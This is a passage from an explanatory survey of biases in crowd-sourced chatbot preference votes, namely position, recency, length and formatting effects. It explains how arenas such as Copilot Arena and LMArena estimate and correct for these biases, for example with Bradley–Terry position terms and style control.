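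The two studies also differ in subject matter, number of replies and payment, so we can't tell how much each of these contributes. A position bonus measured in one product may not apply in another. Arena later added code edits, with the two suggestions shown side by side instead of stacked, but it published the resulting leaderboard without reporting how often each side won.

### Shuffling, hidden names and waiting times

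The usual remedy is randomised presentation, which means choosing each reply's place on the screen at random, separately for each comparison. The placement has to be independent of everything else about the comparison. For example, if a site put the faster reply on top, fast models would get the advantage of that position more often.

Arenas usually hide the models' names too, since users may favour a reply because it came from a famous model. This matters especially in *DSArena* (2026), a site that compares AI systems for data analysis, because the user chooses one of the two models. The site picks the other, shuffles the two results and reveals the names after the vote, so users vote without knowing which result came from the model they chose.

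A third precaution is to show both replies at the same time. Copilot Arena holds back the faster completion until the slower one is ready, so neither model gains by arriving first. But users then have to wait for the slower model, and Chi and colleagues found that the longer the wait, the less likely users were to accept either completion. They therefore picked fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The Bradley–Terry model still works when some pairs appear more often than others, because it accounts for each opponent's strength, but it can't recover the votes of users who lost patience and kept typing.

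Chi and colleagues also added a term for speed to their ranking model. Slower models did slightly worse, with a coefficient of −0.17 and a margin of error that just reaches zero. Users saw both completions at once and couldn't tell which model had been slow, so annoyance at waiting for one of them can't explain the result. If the result isn't chance, the slower models must have differed in some other way.

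Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat site that shows two replies as the models write them, so users can see which is faster. Replies that took longer to load tended to get more votes. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but notes that an unmeasured factor could also explain the link. Adjusting for loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to second and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to third. If slow models write better answers because they spend longer on them, this adjustment removes some real differences in quality along with the bias.

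### What shuffling leaves behind

Shuffling the replies keeps position bias from favoring either model, but the bias still shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 0.5 in log-odds, and being shown on top adds 1.52 to a reply's log-odds of winning. Without position bias, A would win 62.2% of votes. With it, A wins 88.3% when shown on top (0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02) and 26.5% when shown on the bottom (0.5 − 1.52 = −1.02). Shuffling gives the average of the two, 57.4%. A is still ahead, but a plain Bradley–Terry fit would put the gap at 0.30 instead of 0.5.

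The votes also become less informative, because many of them would go to the top reply regardless of which reply it was. The information a vote gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning the vote. This product is 0.235 without position bias and averages 0.149 with it (0.103 when A is on top and 0.195 when it is on the bottom). To measure the gap equally well, a developer would need about 1.6 times as many votes (0.235/0.149) as without the bias, even if they knew the exact size of the bonus. A developer who ignored position and looked only at A's overall win rate of 57.4% would need nearly three times as many to be equally sure that A was better.

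The shrinkage also makes it hard to compare gaps between sites, because the same two models will seem closer together on a site with strong position bias than on one with none. Chi and colleagues calculated Copilot Arena's scores without a term for position, and the best and worst of the ten models were 0.22 apart. When the top place wins 86% of votes, leaving out that term shrinks small gaps to a little under half their true size, so the real difference may be closer to 0.46. This estimate assumes that the top place helps every model equally, and their method also pulled scores towards zero for an unrelated reason.

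If position affects some models more than others, shuffling the order averages out those differences. Averaged over both places, Sonnet won 55.1% of its votes and Flash 48.9%, but the gap of about 6 points didn't match the gap in either place. A company choosing between them for a product that shows one suggestion at a time might care more about how often people accept a completion they see first, and the two models were nearly equal on that measure.

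Hiding the models' names works only until the first vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site reveals the two models after each vote, and users can then continue the conversation with a new pair, which both receive the winning reply as part of it. About 70% of votes are the first in a session and avoid this problem. When LMArena included the later votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash fell less when the previous winning reply had come from another Gemini model, so part of the change seems to depend on whose text a model continues. Shuffling the sides can't remove this effect, because both sides share the same earlier conversation.

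### Adding position to the ranking model

When a site records where each reply appeared, it can estimate the bonus and the models' strengths together. The Bradley–Terry model needs one more term:

log-odds of a vote for A = a − b + kx

Here, a and b are the strengths of the two models, x is 1 when A is on top and −1 when it is on the bottom, and k is the bonus for the top place. In the worked example, A's log-odds were 2.02 on top and −1.02 on the bottom. The difference in strength is half their sum, 0.5, and the bonus is half their difference, 1.52. With many models, a computer fits k along with the strengths. Every vote on the site helps estimate k, so the estimate soon becomes quite precise.

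If votes are coded as wins and losses for the top reply, a constant like k appears in statistical software as the intercept. Scale AI includes an intercept in its rankings. It also adds a term for the model the user was already talking to, because one of the two replies on its site always comes from that model. Users might like the familiar style or want a change, and either would affect the vote wherever the reply appeared.

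Using a single value of k assumes that the top place helps every model equally, which the figures for Gemini Flash give some reason to doubt. A site could estimate a separate bonus for each model, but it would need more votes, and each model would then have one strength on top and another on the bottom. It makes sense to first calculate one leaderboard from top votes and another from bottom votes. If the order is the same in both, one bonus is probably enough.

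### How search engines correct for position

Search engines have the same problem with clicks, since people click the first result partly because it is the one they see. A common way to model this is

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance that they click on the result once they have seen it

The first factor, the chance that a user looks at a given position, is called the propensity. To estimate it, a search engine can swap two results for a small random share of searches. If the same page gets 200 clicks per 1,000 searches in first place and 50 in third, people must be looking at third place a quarter as often as first.

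Inverse-propensity weighting then divides each click by the propensity of its position. If everyone looks at the first result and a quarter of people look at the third, a click on the first counts once and a click on the third counts four times. A page with 50 clicks in third place therefore gets a corrected count of 200, more than a page with 150 clicks in first place. The corrected counts are right on average as long as the propensities are right. But a few stray clicks on a rarely seen result can have a large effect, so engineers often cap the weights, which reduces noise but leaves some bias.

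The same idea has to be adjusted for Copilot Arena, because a user who never looks at the bottom completion still votes for the top one. If 64% of users always press Tab to accept the top completion, the propensity of the bottom place is 36%, and only bottom votes are sure to come from users who compared the two. Suppose A wins 23.4% of votes when it is shown below B, and B wins 12.6% when it is shown below A. Dividing both by 0.36 gives 65% and 35%, the shares that A and B would win if everyone compared them. These should add up to 100%, so a total far from that would suggest that the propensity is wrong.

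Inverse weighting can also correct for how a site chooses its pairs. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has people play two AI-built games and vote for the better one. It weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would pick that pairing, so pairings that the site picks often don't dominate the ranking. The weighting doesn't adjust for the order in which people play the games, which the site randomises separately.

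### Why shuffling can't repair old logs

All of these corrections require replies to have appeared in different places. Suppose a company always put its new model on top and its old one on the bottom, and the new model won 82% of the votes. That advantage, 1.52 in log-odds, could come entirely from the top place, entirely from the new model being better, or from any mix of the two, and every split would fit the log equally well. Swapping the replies in half of the records afterwards doesn't help, because users still saw the new model on top every time they voted.

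Testing an automatic evaluator with replies in a fixed order can make it look more accurate than it is. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the first version of a program that predicts which of two replies people prefer seemed to be right 94.9% of the time, but the test data mistakenly put the preferred reply first in every pair. When tested in both orders, the program chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. With the replies in random order, its accuracy would have been 65.1% at best.

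Using a bonus estimated for another product is also risky. With the 0.17 from PRISM-X, the company would conclude that its new model would win 79% of votes if position had no effect, but with the 1.52 from Copilot Arena, it would conclude that the two models were equal.

Logs with three or more models are sometimes enough to estimate the position bonus, even if each pair always appeared in the same order. Suppose A was always shown above B, B above C, and A above C, and the top reply won 82% of votes in all three pairings. An 82% win rate corresponds to a log-odds gap of 1.52. If A were really better than B by 1.52, and B better than C by the same amount, A should beat C by 3.04 and win about 95% of the time. It won only 82%, so under the Bradley–Terry model the three must be equally good and the whole 1.52 is a position bonus. This estimate depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula being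 exactly right, and real votes don't follow it exactly.

It is safer to start shuffling and measure the bonus directly. About 1,000 votes on replies shown in random order would be enough to estimate a bonus of this size to within roughly 0.17. The company could then subtract the bonus from its old results for other models, provided that the interface and the users haven't changed and that the top place helps those models equally.

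## Does the last thing read or said weigh too much?

A recency effect is extra weight given to whatever someone read or experienced last. A user comparing two replies may better remember the one they read last. A user rating a whole conversation may give the final exchange more weight than everything before it. People's judgment may also change over a session, between the first reply they rate and the fiftieth. There is very little direct evidence of these effects in people using chatbots for their own purposes. Most of what we know comes from paid raters, search studies and much older psychology experiments.

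Users may not read two replies in the order they appear on the screen. On a site that shows both replies as the models write them, a user may start with whichever finishes first. If that is the right-hand reply, they read the left-hand one last, and the order may reverse in the next comparison. The site's logs record where each reply appeared but not which one the user read first. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the French government's arena, which waits and shows both replies at once. They warn that differences in generation time may still affect users' attention, and that some users may not read both replies carefully.

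### What the original experiments found

When people hear a list of words and then recall as many as they can, they usually do best on the last few, fairly well on the first few and worst on the middle. Bennet Murdock showed this in 1962 with lists of 10 to 40 words. Doing another mental task for 15 to 30 seconds before recall can remove the advantage of the last words.

Remembering something better doesn't mean liking it more, and people often give more weight to what came first when they make judgments. In 1946, Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing a person. Those who heard "intelligent" first and "envious" last formed a better impression than those who heard the same words in reverse order.

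Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, cite research suggesting that the recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately. In one of the cited experiments, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) presented people with the two sides of a lawsuit. People favored the second side when they heard it a week after the first and judged immediately. They favored the first side when they heard both back to back and judged a week later. Neither side had a clear advantage when people heard both back to back and judged immediately, which is the condition most like comparing two chatbot replies.

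According to the peak-end rule, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Although the longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, 69% of the students chose to repeat it. By analogy, a user might forgive a frustrating conversation that ended well.

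Survey researchers have found that order effects also depend on whether people read or hear the options. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported in 1987 that people who chose from a printed list of desirable qualities in a child favoured the ones near the top. Other researchers have often found that people favour the last option when they hear the options without seeing them. A reader can stop at the first acceptable option, while a listener has to wait for the end and then remembers the last option best. If the same is true of chatbot replies, recency should bias comparisons of spoken replies more than comparisons of written ones.

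### The reply read last

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that paid raters slightly favoured the second reply. They preferred it in 41.6% of tasks and the first reply in 36.5%, and their verdicts balanced out in the rest. Excluding those balanced tasks, the second reply won about 53% of the time, an advantage of 0.13 in log-odds. Most of the gap came from tasks where the raters thought one reply was only slightly better.

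Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have read Response 2 last and remembered it better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. The raters had scored each reply separately before choosing, and Response 2 received the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. If the second replies were better, that would explain why Response 2 led in both scores and choices, but so would a recency effect that influenced both. Showing the same pairs in both orders would have distinguished the two explanations.

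An experiment on debates between AI systems suggests instead that the side that speaks first has an advantage. In these debates, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 paid participants each judge one written debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. The sides took turns giving three speeches each, so whoever spoke second also had the last word. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers hadn't added rhetorical tricks to either side, the figures were 75% and 32%.

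Across all the debates, judges sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time. This is limited evidence against recency, because the researchers used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. Speaking first may have helped, or the first two mysteries may have been easier to solve.

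Language models that judged the same debates did no better on those two mysteries. Without the added tricks, six models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. But models can have their own order biases, and the stories that are hard for them may differ from those that are hard for people. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

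### Does a reply's opening count for more?

Order could also matter within a single reply. Termignon and colleagues list "prefix bias" among the known problems with preference data, and describe it as the disproportionate influence of a reply's early parts on people's judgments. They did not measure it themselves, and the paper they cite, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for something else.

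Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on existing preference data, then added short statements of identity to the beginning of replies. One model, trained on Reddit users' votes on legal advice, scored a reply beginning with "I am a woman" higher than the same reply beginning with "I am a man" about 90% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to the worse of two different replies and left the better one unchanged, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

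This is a serious fault in a reward model, but it isn't evidence of how much weight people give to an opening, because the judge was a model. The researchers also didn't test whether the same sentence would have had the same effect at the end of the reply. A user who reads only the first few lines plausibly judges the reply by them, but neither work measures how often this happens.

### The last turn of a conversation

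Studies of search engines give some support for a recency effect. According to *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024), user studies have found that recency affects people's satisfaction with a whole search session. Of the measures the paper reviews, those that give later searches more weight match satisfaction best. But later searches may actually matter more, since people who find what they need at once have no reason to search again.

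The same difficulty affects Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*. They paid 32 people to judge 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn had more weight in the overall rating than earlier turns. Of the judges' comments explaining their ratings, 10.8% mentioned success at the end, as in "The system finally recommends a good movie at the very end". The purpose of each conversation was to find a film, so a judge who cared mostly about whether it ended with one wasn't necessarily biased.

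Smith and colleagues asked paid raters to chat with a bot for six turns, judge each of its replies and then score the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Judgments of later replies generally predicted the final score better than judgments of earlier ones, which the researchers call a possible recency bias. The chats had no task to complete, so success at the end can't explain this. However, the researchers note that the first few lines were mostly greetings and pleasantries. Raters learn little about a bot from these, so they have good reason to give them little weight.

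Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite. They recruited 51 university students and staff to ask their own questions, while other people searched the web and played the AI assistant. Afterwards, the users rated each turn and then the whole conversation. The researchers used the turn ratings to predict which of a user's conversations had the higher overall rating, and the predictions were better when early turns had more weight. Users went back over every turn before giving the overall rating, which may have refreshed their memory of the beginning. Chatbot users rarely go back over a conversation before they click.

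These results may conflict less than they seem to. Users were probably helped most by the early answers in Chu and colleagues' conversations, most by the last suggestion in the film conversations, and hardly at all by the greetings. If people give more weight to the turns that help them most, the pattern will differ between tasks even without memory bias. To measure recency alone, researchers could have users ask a chatbot five unrelated questions in random order and then rate the session. Each question would come last equally often, so any extra weight on the last answer would have to come from its timing.

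### Which turn earned the thumbs-up?

Giving the last reply extra weight can change which model users rate higher. Suppose two models each give five replies that matter equally to the user. Model A's replies deserve scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.6. Model B's deserve 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5, an average of 2.6. If the last reply counts for half of the user's overall rating and the other four share the rest equally, A gets 3.0 and B gets 3.5. B gets the higher rating whenever the last reply counts for more than 40%, which is twice its equal share of 20%.

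Even if users weighed every turn correctly, a developer would still have to work out which reply earned the rating, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet gives the wrong total. The chatbot blames the wrong formula, and the user spends twenty minutes changing it. The chatbot then finds the real error. The user writes "that works, thanks", the chatbot answers "You're welcome!", and the user clicks thumbs-up on that last message. If the developer treats the click as a rating of that message alone, training rewards the pleasantry, not the solution. Giving every reply the same credit rewards the solution, but also the wrong diagnosis.

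Equal credit can still work on average. If conversations with a wrong first diagnosis end in a thumbs-up 60% of the time and those with a right one 80% of the time, right diagnoses will collect more credit. With about 40 rated conversations of each kind, the gap would be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. If the gap were only two points, from 78% to 80%, it would take about 3,300 of each. The comparison is also unfair if wrong diagnoses are more common on hard problems, which would get fewer thumbs-up anyway. If the user never discovers an early mistake, no way of dividing the credit will penalise it.

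### Do raters change during a session?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing work, such as reading a lot of material about violence or self-harm, may lead paid raters to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet. Most of the evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how many raters who compare chatbot replies work under similar conditions.

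Their calculation, which uses illustrative numbers, shows why the effect would matter if it exists. If 20% of judgments come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply's overall share of votes rises by three points. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. The hypothesis predicts that preferences will drift within a session, and the authors say that finding no drift would count against it.

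A company could check this by comparing each rater's early and late judgments, as long as it assigns the tasks in random order. Otherwise, a change in the tasks could look like a change in the rater. Tiredness or boredom could also cause drift, so finding drift wouldn't prove that distress was responsible. Users of public arenas have less time to change, since about 70% of Arena's votes are the first in a session. The voters who continued were no harsher after seeing a very strong model.

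### Rating each turn, shuffling the order and waiting

Rating every turn would make it easier to see which replies a user liked, but few users would do it. The developers at Google rated only 0.6% of turns. An automated judge can supply the missing ratings. The one in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each reply, using the conversation so far and information about the user. It doesn't use what happens next, so, like a user who rates each reply on arrival, it can't mark down advice that seems sensible but later turns out to be wrong.

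Final scores can also separate models better than turn ratings do. Smith and colleagues compared three pairs of models on three questions each. The model they expected to be better won 52% to 64% of the time on turn ratings and 58% to 73% on final scores, and final scores gave the clearer result in all nine comparisons. But final scores varied more when the researchers repeated the measurement, and averaging the two could separate the models slightly faster than final scores alone. Collecting both seems sensible where people are willing to give them.

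To separate the effect of side from the effect of order, a site that shows replies in pairs could reveal one shortly before the other and choose at random which comes first, independently of which side each is on. Suppose being on the left adds 0.1 to a reply's log-odds of winning and being revealed last adds 0.2, while being on the right or revealed first subtracts the same amounts. If the two replies are equally good, the left one has log-odds of 0.3 when it comes last and −0.1 when it comes first. Half the sum of these is the effect of side, 0.1, and half the difference is the effect of order, 0.2. If the left reply always came first, the site would measure only the −0.1 and might conclude that users slightly favour the right-hand side. Users may still reread the first reply before voting, and the delay will annoy some of them.

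Asking for a rating a day later lets the memory of the last message fade and gives users time to find out whether the advice worked. The delay may not do much about the peak-end rule, which concerns how people remember an experience. Fewer people would probably answer, and those who did might be the ones for whom the advice had worked well or failed badly. A developer could ask one random group of users immediately and another the next day. If enough people in both groups answered, a difference in their ratings would show that waiting matters, but not whether users had forgotten the ending or had discovered that the answer was wrong.

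## Do longer replies win because they are better?

A site can randomize which reply goes on the left, but it can't randomize a reply's length without changing its text. Votes show how often longer replies win, and the dispute is about how much of that is due to length bias, the term L in the vote equation.

### How often does the longer reply win?

In *BLEUBERI* (2025), a rule that always picks the longer of two replies agreed with 65.1% of users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Two reward models agreed with about 77% of the same votes, so choosing by length alone achieved just over half of their improvement over coin-flipping.

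*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger share. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people at a research conference and online then voted on anonymous pairs of answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. When it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, it won 57%, which is barely distinguishable from an even split with so few votes in this group. When it was more than 6.7 times as long, it won 81%. Instant clicks can't explain this, because the researchers had removed votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. But some of the chatbots wrote very little. A fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated one were shorter than 150 characters, and a longer answer may beat one that short because it is better.

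In PRISM-X, where paid participants picked their favourite of four first replies, each additional 100 characters (about 17 words) went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If two replies are otherwise equal and one is 100 characters longer, it should win about 61% of the time. The models' average lengths weren't far apart: 306 characters for the generic model, 355 for the two models trained on people's ratings and 262 for the one given a description of the participant. Even so, these gaps are large enough to account for much of the difference in how often people chose each model:

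| Model, compared with the generic one | Average difference in characters | Odds of being chosen, predicted from length alone | Actual odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Also adapted to that person's ratings | +49 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Trained on the whole group's ratings | +49 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Given a description of the person | −44 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

These predictions are rough because they use average lengths, but a regression by Kirk and colleagues gives a similar result. When they controlled for reply length, the differences between models shrank. The model adapted to each person kept a clear lead over the generic one, while the lead of the model trained on the whole group shrank much more. The penalty for the model with the description was no longer distinguishable from zero in people's choices and rankings, which suggests that people had disliked it mostly because its replies were short.

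### Why whole conversations can't show the cause

Longer conversations also did better in PRISM-X, where each additional 100 characters a model wrote over the whole conversation was associated with 1.15 times the odds of being ranked first. People may prefer models that write more, but they also talk more to models they like, and a model that gets more messages produces more text. If every reply is 300 characters long and a participant sends two messages to a dull model and six to an interesting one, the dull model produces 600 characters and the interesting one 1,800.

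The first reply avoids this problem because the model writes it before the user can react, so Kirk and colleagues rely on first replies for their main estimate. Zilinskas and colleagues, who studied the French arena compar:IA, counted only the text on the screen when the user voted. In 11.2% of their battles the conversation continued after the vote, and counting the later text would have mixed effects of the vote with its causes. Their method still counts text that a user asked for before voting because they already liked a model.

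Even for first replies, we know only that length and preference are correlated. A model that interpreted the question better may have written a longer reply because it had more relevant information to include.

### Padding or information?

Those who call length a bias argue that people mistake a long reply for a thorough one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in pairwise judgments of replies to clinical vignettes, the winning replies were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the measures that matter for patient safety. The vignettes were prepared cases, not users' own questions, but a person who asks a chatbot about a rash is hardly better able to notice what a long, confident reply has left out.

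Others answer that longer replies contain more of what users want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes a reply's win rate to its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers whether the reply is correct, consistent and free of toxic content, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, and usually grows with length. Suppose one reply correctly lists two side effects of a medicine and another correctly lists eight. They are about equally desirable, but the second has more information mass. Adding a paragraph that repeats the eight side effects would make it longer without adding much information. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass.

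This account comes from work on language models that act as judges, and it may not apply to people. People have to spend time reading the extra text, and unlike a model judge, they may be bored or in a hurry. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which uses a model judge to compare chatbots, gives some evidence that model judges overvalue length. Removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts brought its ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters (the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). But in *PARIKSHA*, human evaluators favoured longer replies slightly more than the model judges did, and in PRISM-X, simulated and real users favoured length about equally.

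Information mass also falls under two terms in the vote equation, because useful information counts towards Q, while information that only makes the reply look impressive counts towards L. For example, a list of eight side effects is useful to someone choosing a medicine but a nuisance to someone who only asked whether they can take it with food.

The PRISM-X data offer some support for the view that longer replies win because they contain more useful information. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the conversations for specificity, meaning concrete, tailored content rather than generic platitudes. With length held constant, specificity predicted ratings more strongly than the other three traits they measured, and one more point on its ten-point scale went with 4.9 more points on the participants' 100-point scale. So people responded to content as well as length. But they also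 rewarded sycophancy (2.2 points), so not everything they liked was useful information.

The effect of length also weakens as answers get longer. In the compar:IA votes, a typical difference in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6% higher odds when they were already long. We would expect this if voters reward useful content, and the first few sentences usually add some while the fifteenth paragraph rarely does. A preference for length itself has no obvious reason to fade, although readers who skim might also stop noticing length beyond a certain point.

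### When length makes little difference

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected replies in comparisons made by human annotators and GPT-3.5. All the replies came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with a maximum length of 128 (presumably tokens, or roughly 100 words). When replies are all short and in the same style, there is little room for a length bias to appear.

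*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the chosen replies in a set of human preference data were about 2.9 words longer on average than the rejected ones. Even with an average difference this small, the longer reply can win more often than the shorter one. If the two replies typically differ by 30 words and the longer one wins 55% of the time, the chosen reply will be longer by 0.55 × 30 − 0.45 × 30 = 3 words on average.

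In *PARIKSHA*, the preference for longer replies grew with the gap in length but fell once the gap exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest replies contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages tested. If so, people notice when extra text is worthless, at least when it is gibberish.

The effect may have reversed for code edits in Copilot Arena, where a programmer highlights some code, describes a change and chooses between two suggested versions. Arena found that people tended to prefer shorter responses. A programmer who asked for a small fix doesn't need 40 extra lines and may have to maintain them. But the analysis compared the average response lengths of only six models over about 3,000 votes, and Arena warns that model quality may explain the result. If the best models happened to write compact code, users would seem to prefer short edits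 even if they didn't care about length.

### Bold text, lists and headings

Long replies also tend to have more formatting, which makes it hard to tell which of the two users like. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how a reply's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more bold text than the other reply, which is a typical difference between two replies. Considered alone, bold text went with 27% higher odds, but that figure includes the effects of other features that usually accompany bold text. It fell to 19% when they included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they added length and measures of the language used. Considering the five kinds of formatting together also lowered the figure for headings from 22% to 9% and the figure for lists from 17% to 7%.

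In the full analysis, greater length was associated with 8% higher odds of winning. This association was weaker than the one for bold text and about half as strong as the one for variety of vocabulary (17%). Variety of vocabulary was almost unrelated to length, so it can't simply be a proxy for longer replies, though replies full of technical terms would also score highly on it.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, it was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have read more of a model's text. Or, since users chose whether to continue, those who did may have been more careful readers. Formatting can also make a reply more useful without changing its facts, for example when a heading helps someone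 find the paragraph they need.

### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published a way to adjust its leaderboard for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) began with two puzzles: why was the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and why was Claude ranked so low? The method, called style control, has four steps:

1. For every vote, count four things in each reply: tokens (words or parts of words), headings, pieces of bold text and lists.
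2. For each of these, divide the difference between the replies by their sum: (A − B) / (A + B). Replies of 520 and 500 tokens get 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.
3. Rescale the results so that one unit is one standard deviation across all votes. This makes the effects of length and formatting comparable.
4. Add the four rescaled differences to the Bradley–Terry model, and estimate their coefficients together with the strengths of all the models.

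The model for a vote is then

log-odds of a vote for A = a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z is a rescaled difference from step 3, and each g is the weight voters as a group seem to give the corresponding feature. The leaderboard lists only the strengths, a and b. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the question these strengths are meant to answer: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

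LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so a reply that is longer by one standard deviation should win about 56% of votes against one from an equally strong model. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 because it then included part of the effect of length. Huang and colleagues used the same four features, but in their first round of votes the coefficients for lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) were larger than the one for length (0.17). The relative effects of length and formatting seem to depend on the models and voters.

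Style control left the top of the overall ranking alone but moved several well-known models further down the list:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

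Adjusting for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank more than adjusting for length did, even though length had the largest coefficient. A coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference between two replies, but a model's rank also depends on how consistently its replies differ from other models' replies.

According to Huang and colleagues, the style-controlled ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena has also published a version that adjusts for sentiment. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the web search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, the site used the same method as style control to adjust for two other biases it had found in votes from ordinary one-model chats. These votes favoured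 the reply on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

### Two equal models, one of them wordy

Suppose models A and B are equally good. In half of their battles, A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200. In the other half, both write 300. The relative difference in the first half is (600 − 200) / 800 = 0.5. If the standard deviation across the site is 0.25, this becomes z = 2. Suppose voters give length a weight of 0.25, almost exactly the LMSYS estimate:

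| Battles | A's tokens | B's tokens | z | Log-odds of a vote for A | A's share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 600 | 200 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Second half | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A wins 56% of the votes overall. The plain Bradley–Terry model rates A stronger by 0.25 in log-odds, or 43 points on Arena's scale. With style control, the battles at equal length give a − b = 0, so A and B are correctly rated as equal. The other battles give a − b + 2g = 0.5, so g = 0.25.

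This works because A's reply wasn't always longer. If A had written 600 tokens and B 200 in every battle, it would be impossible to separate strength from length, just as it is impossible to separate strength from position when one model always appears on top. On a real leaderboard, votes on other models provide the estimate of g, which is reasonable only if voters treat length the same way in all those battles.

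### When the correction takes away earned credit

Now suppose that voters had no length bias, but the questions in the first half needed a detailed explanation and A's additional 400 tokens made its replies better by 0.5. The votes would be the same as in the table, so style control would make the same correction, and A would lose 43 points it had earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

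If style control removed mainly bias, we would expect adjusted rankings to agree better than raw ones with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven capability benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered agreement on all seven, although none of the changes was statistically clear. After they adjusted for length and language as well, agreement was lower than for the raw ranking on six of the seven. On the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.64 across 38 models.

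This comparison isn't decisive, because benchmarks don't penalise a capable model for writing replies that users find tiring. It also left out some of the models that the correction affects most. On the live compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, and neither model was among the 38 compared. Someone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the better model will find the adjusted ranking more plausible, but that belief doesn't come from these votes. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

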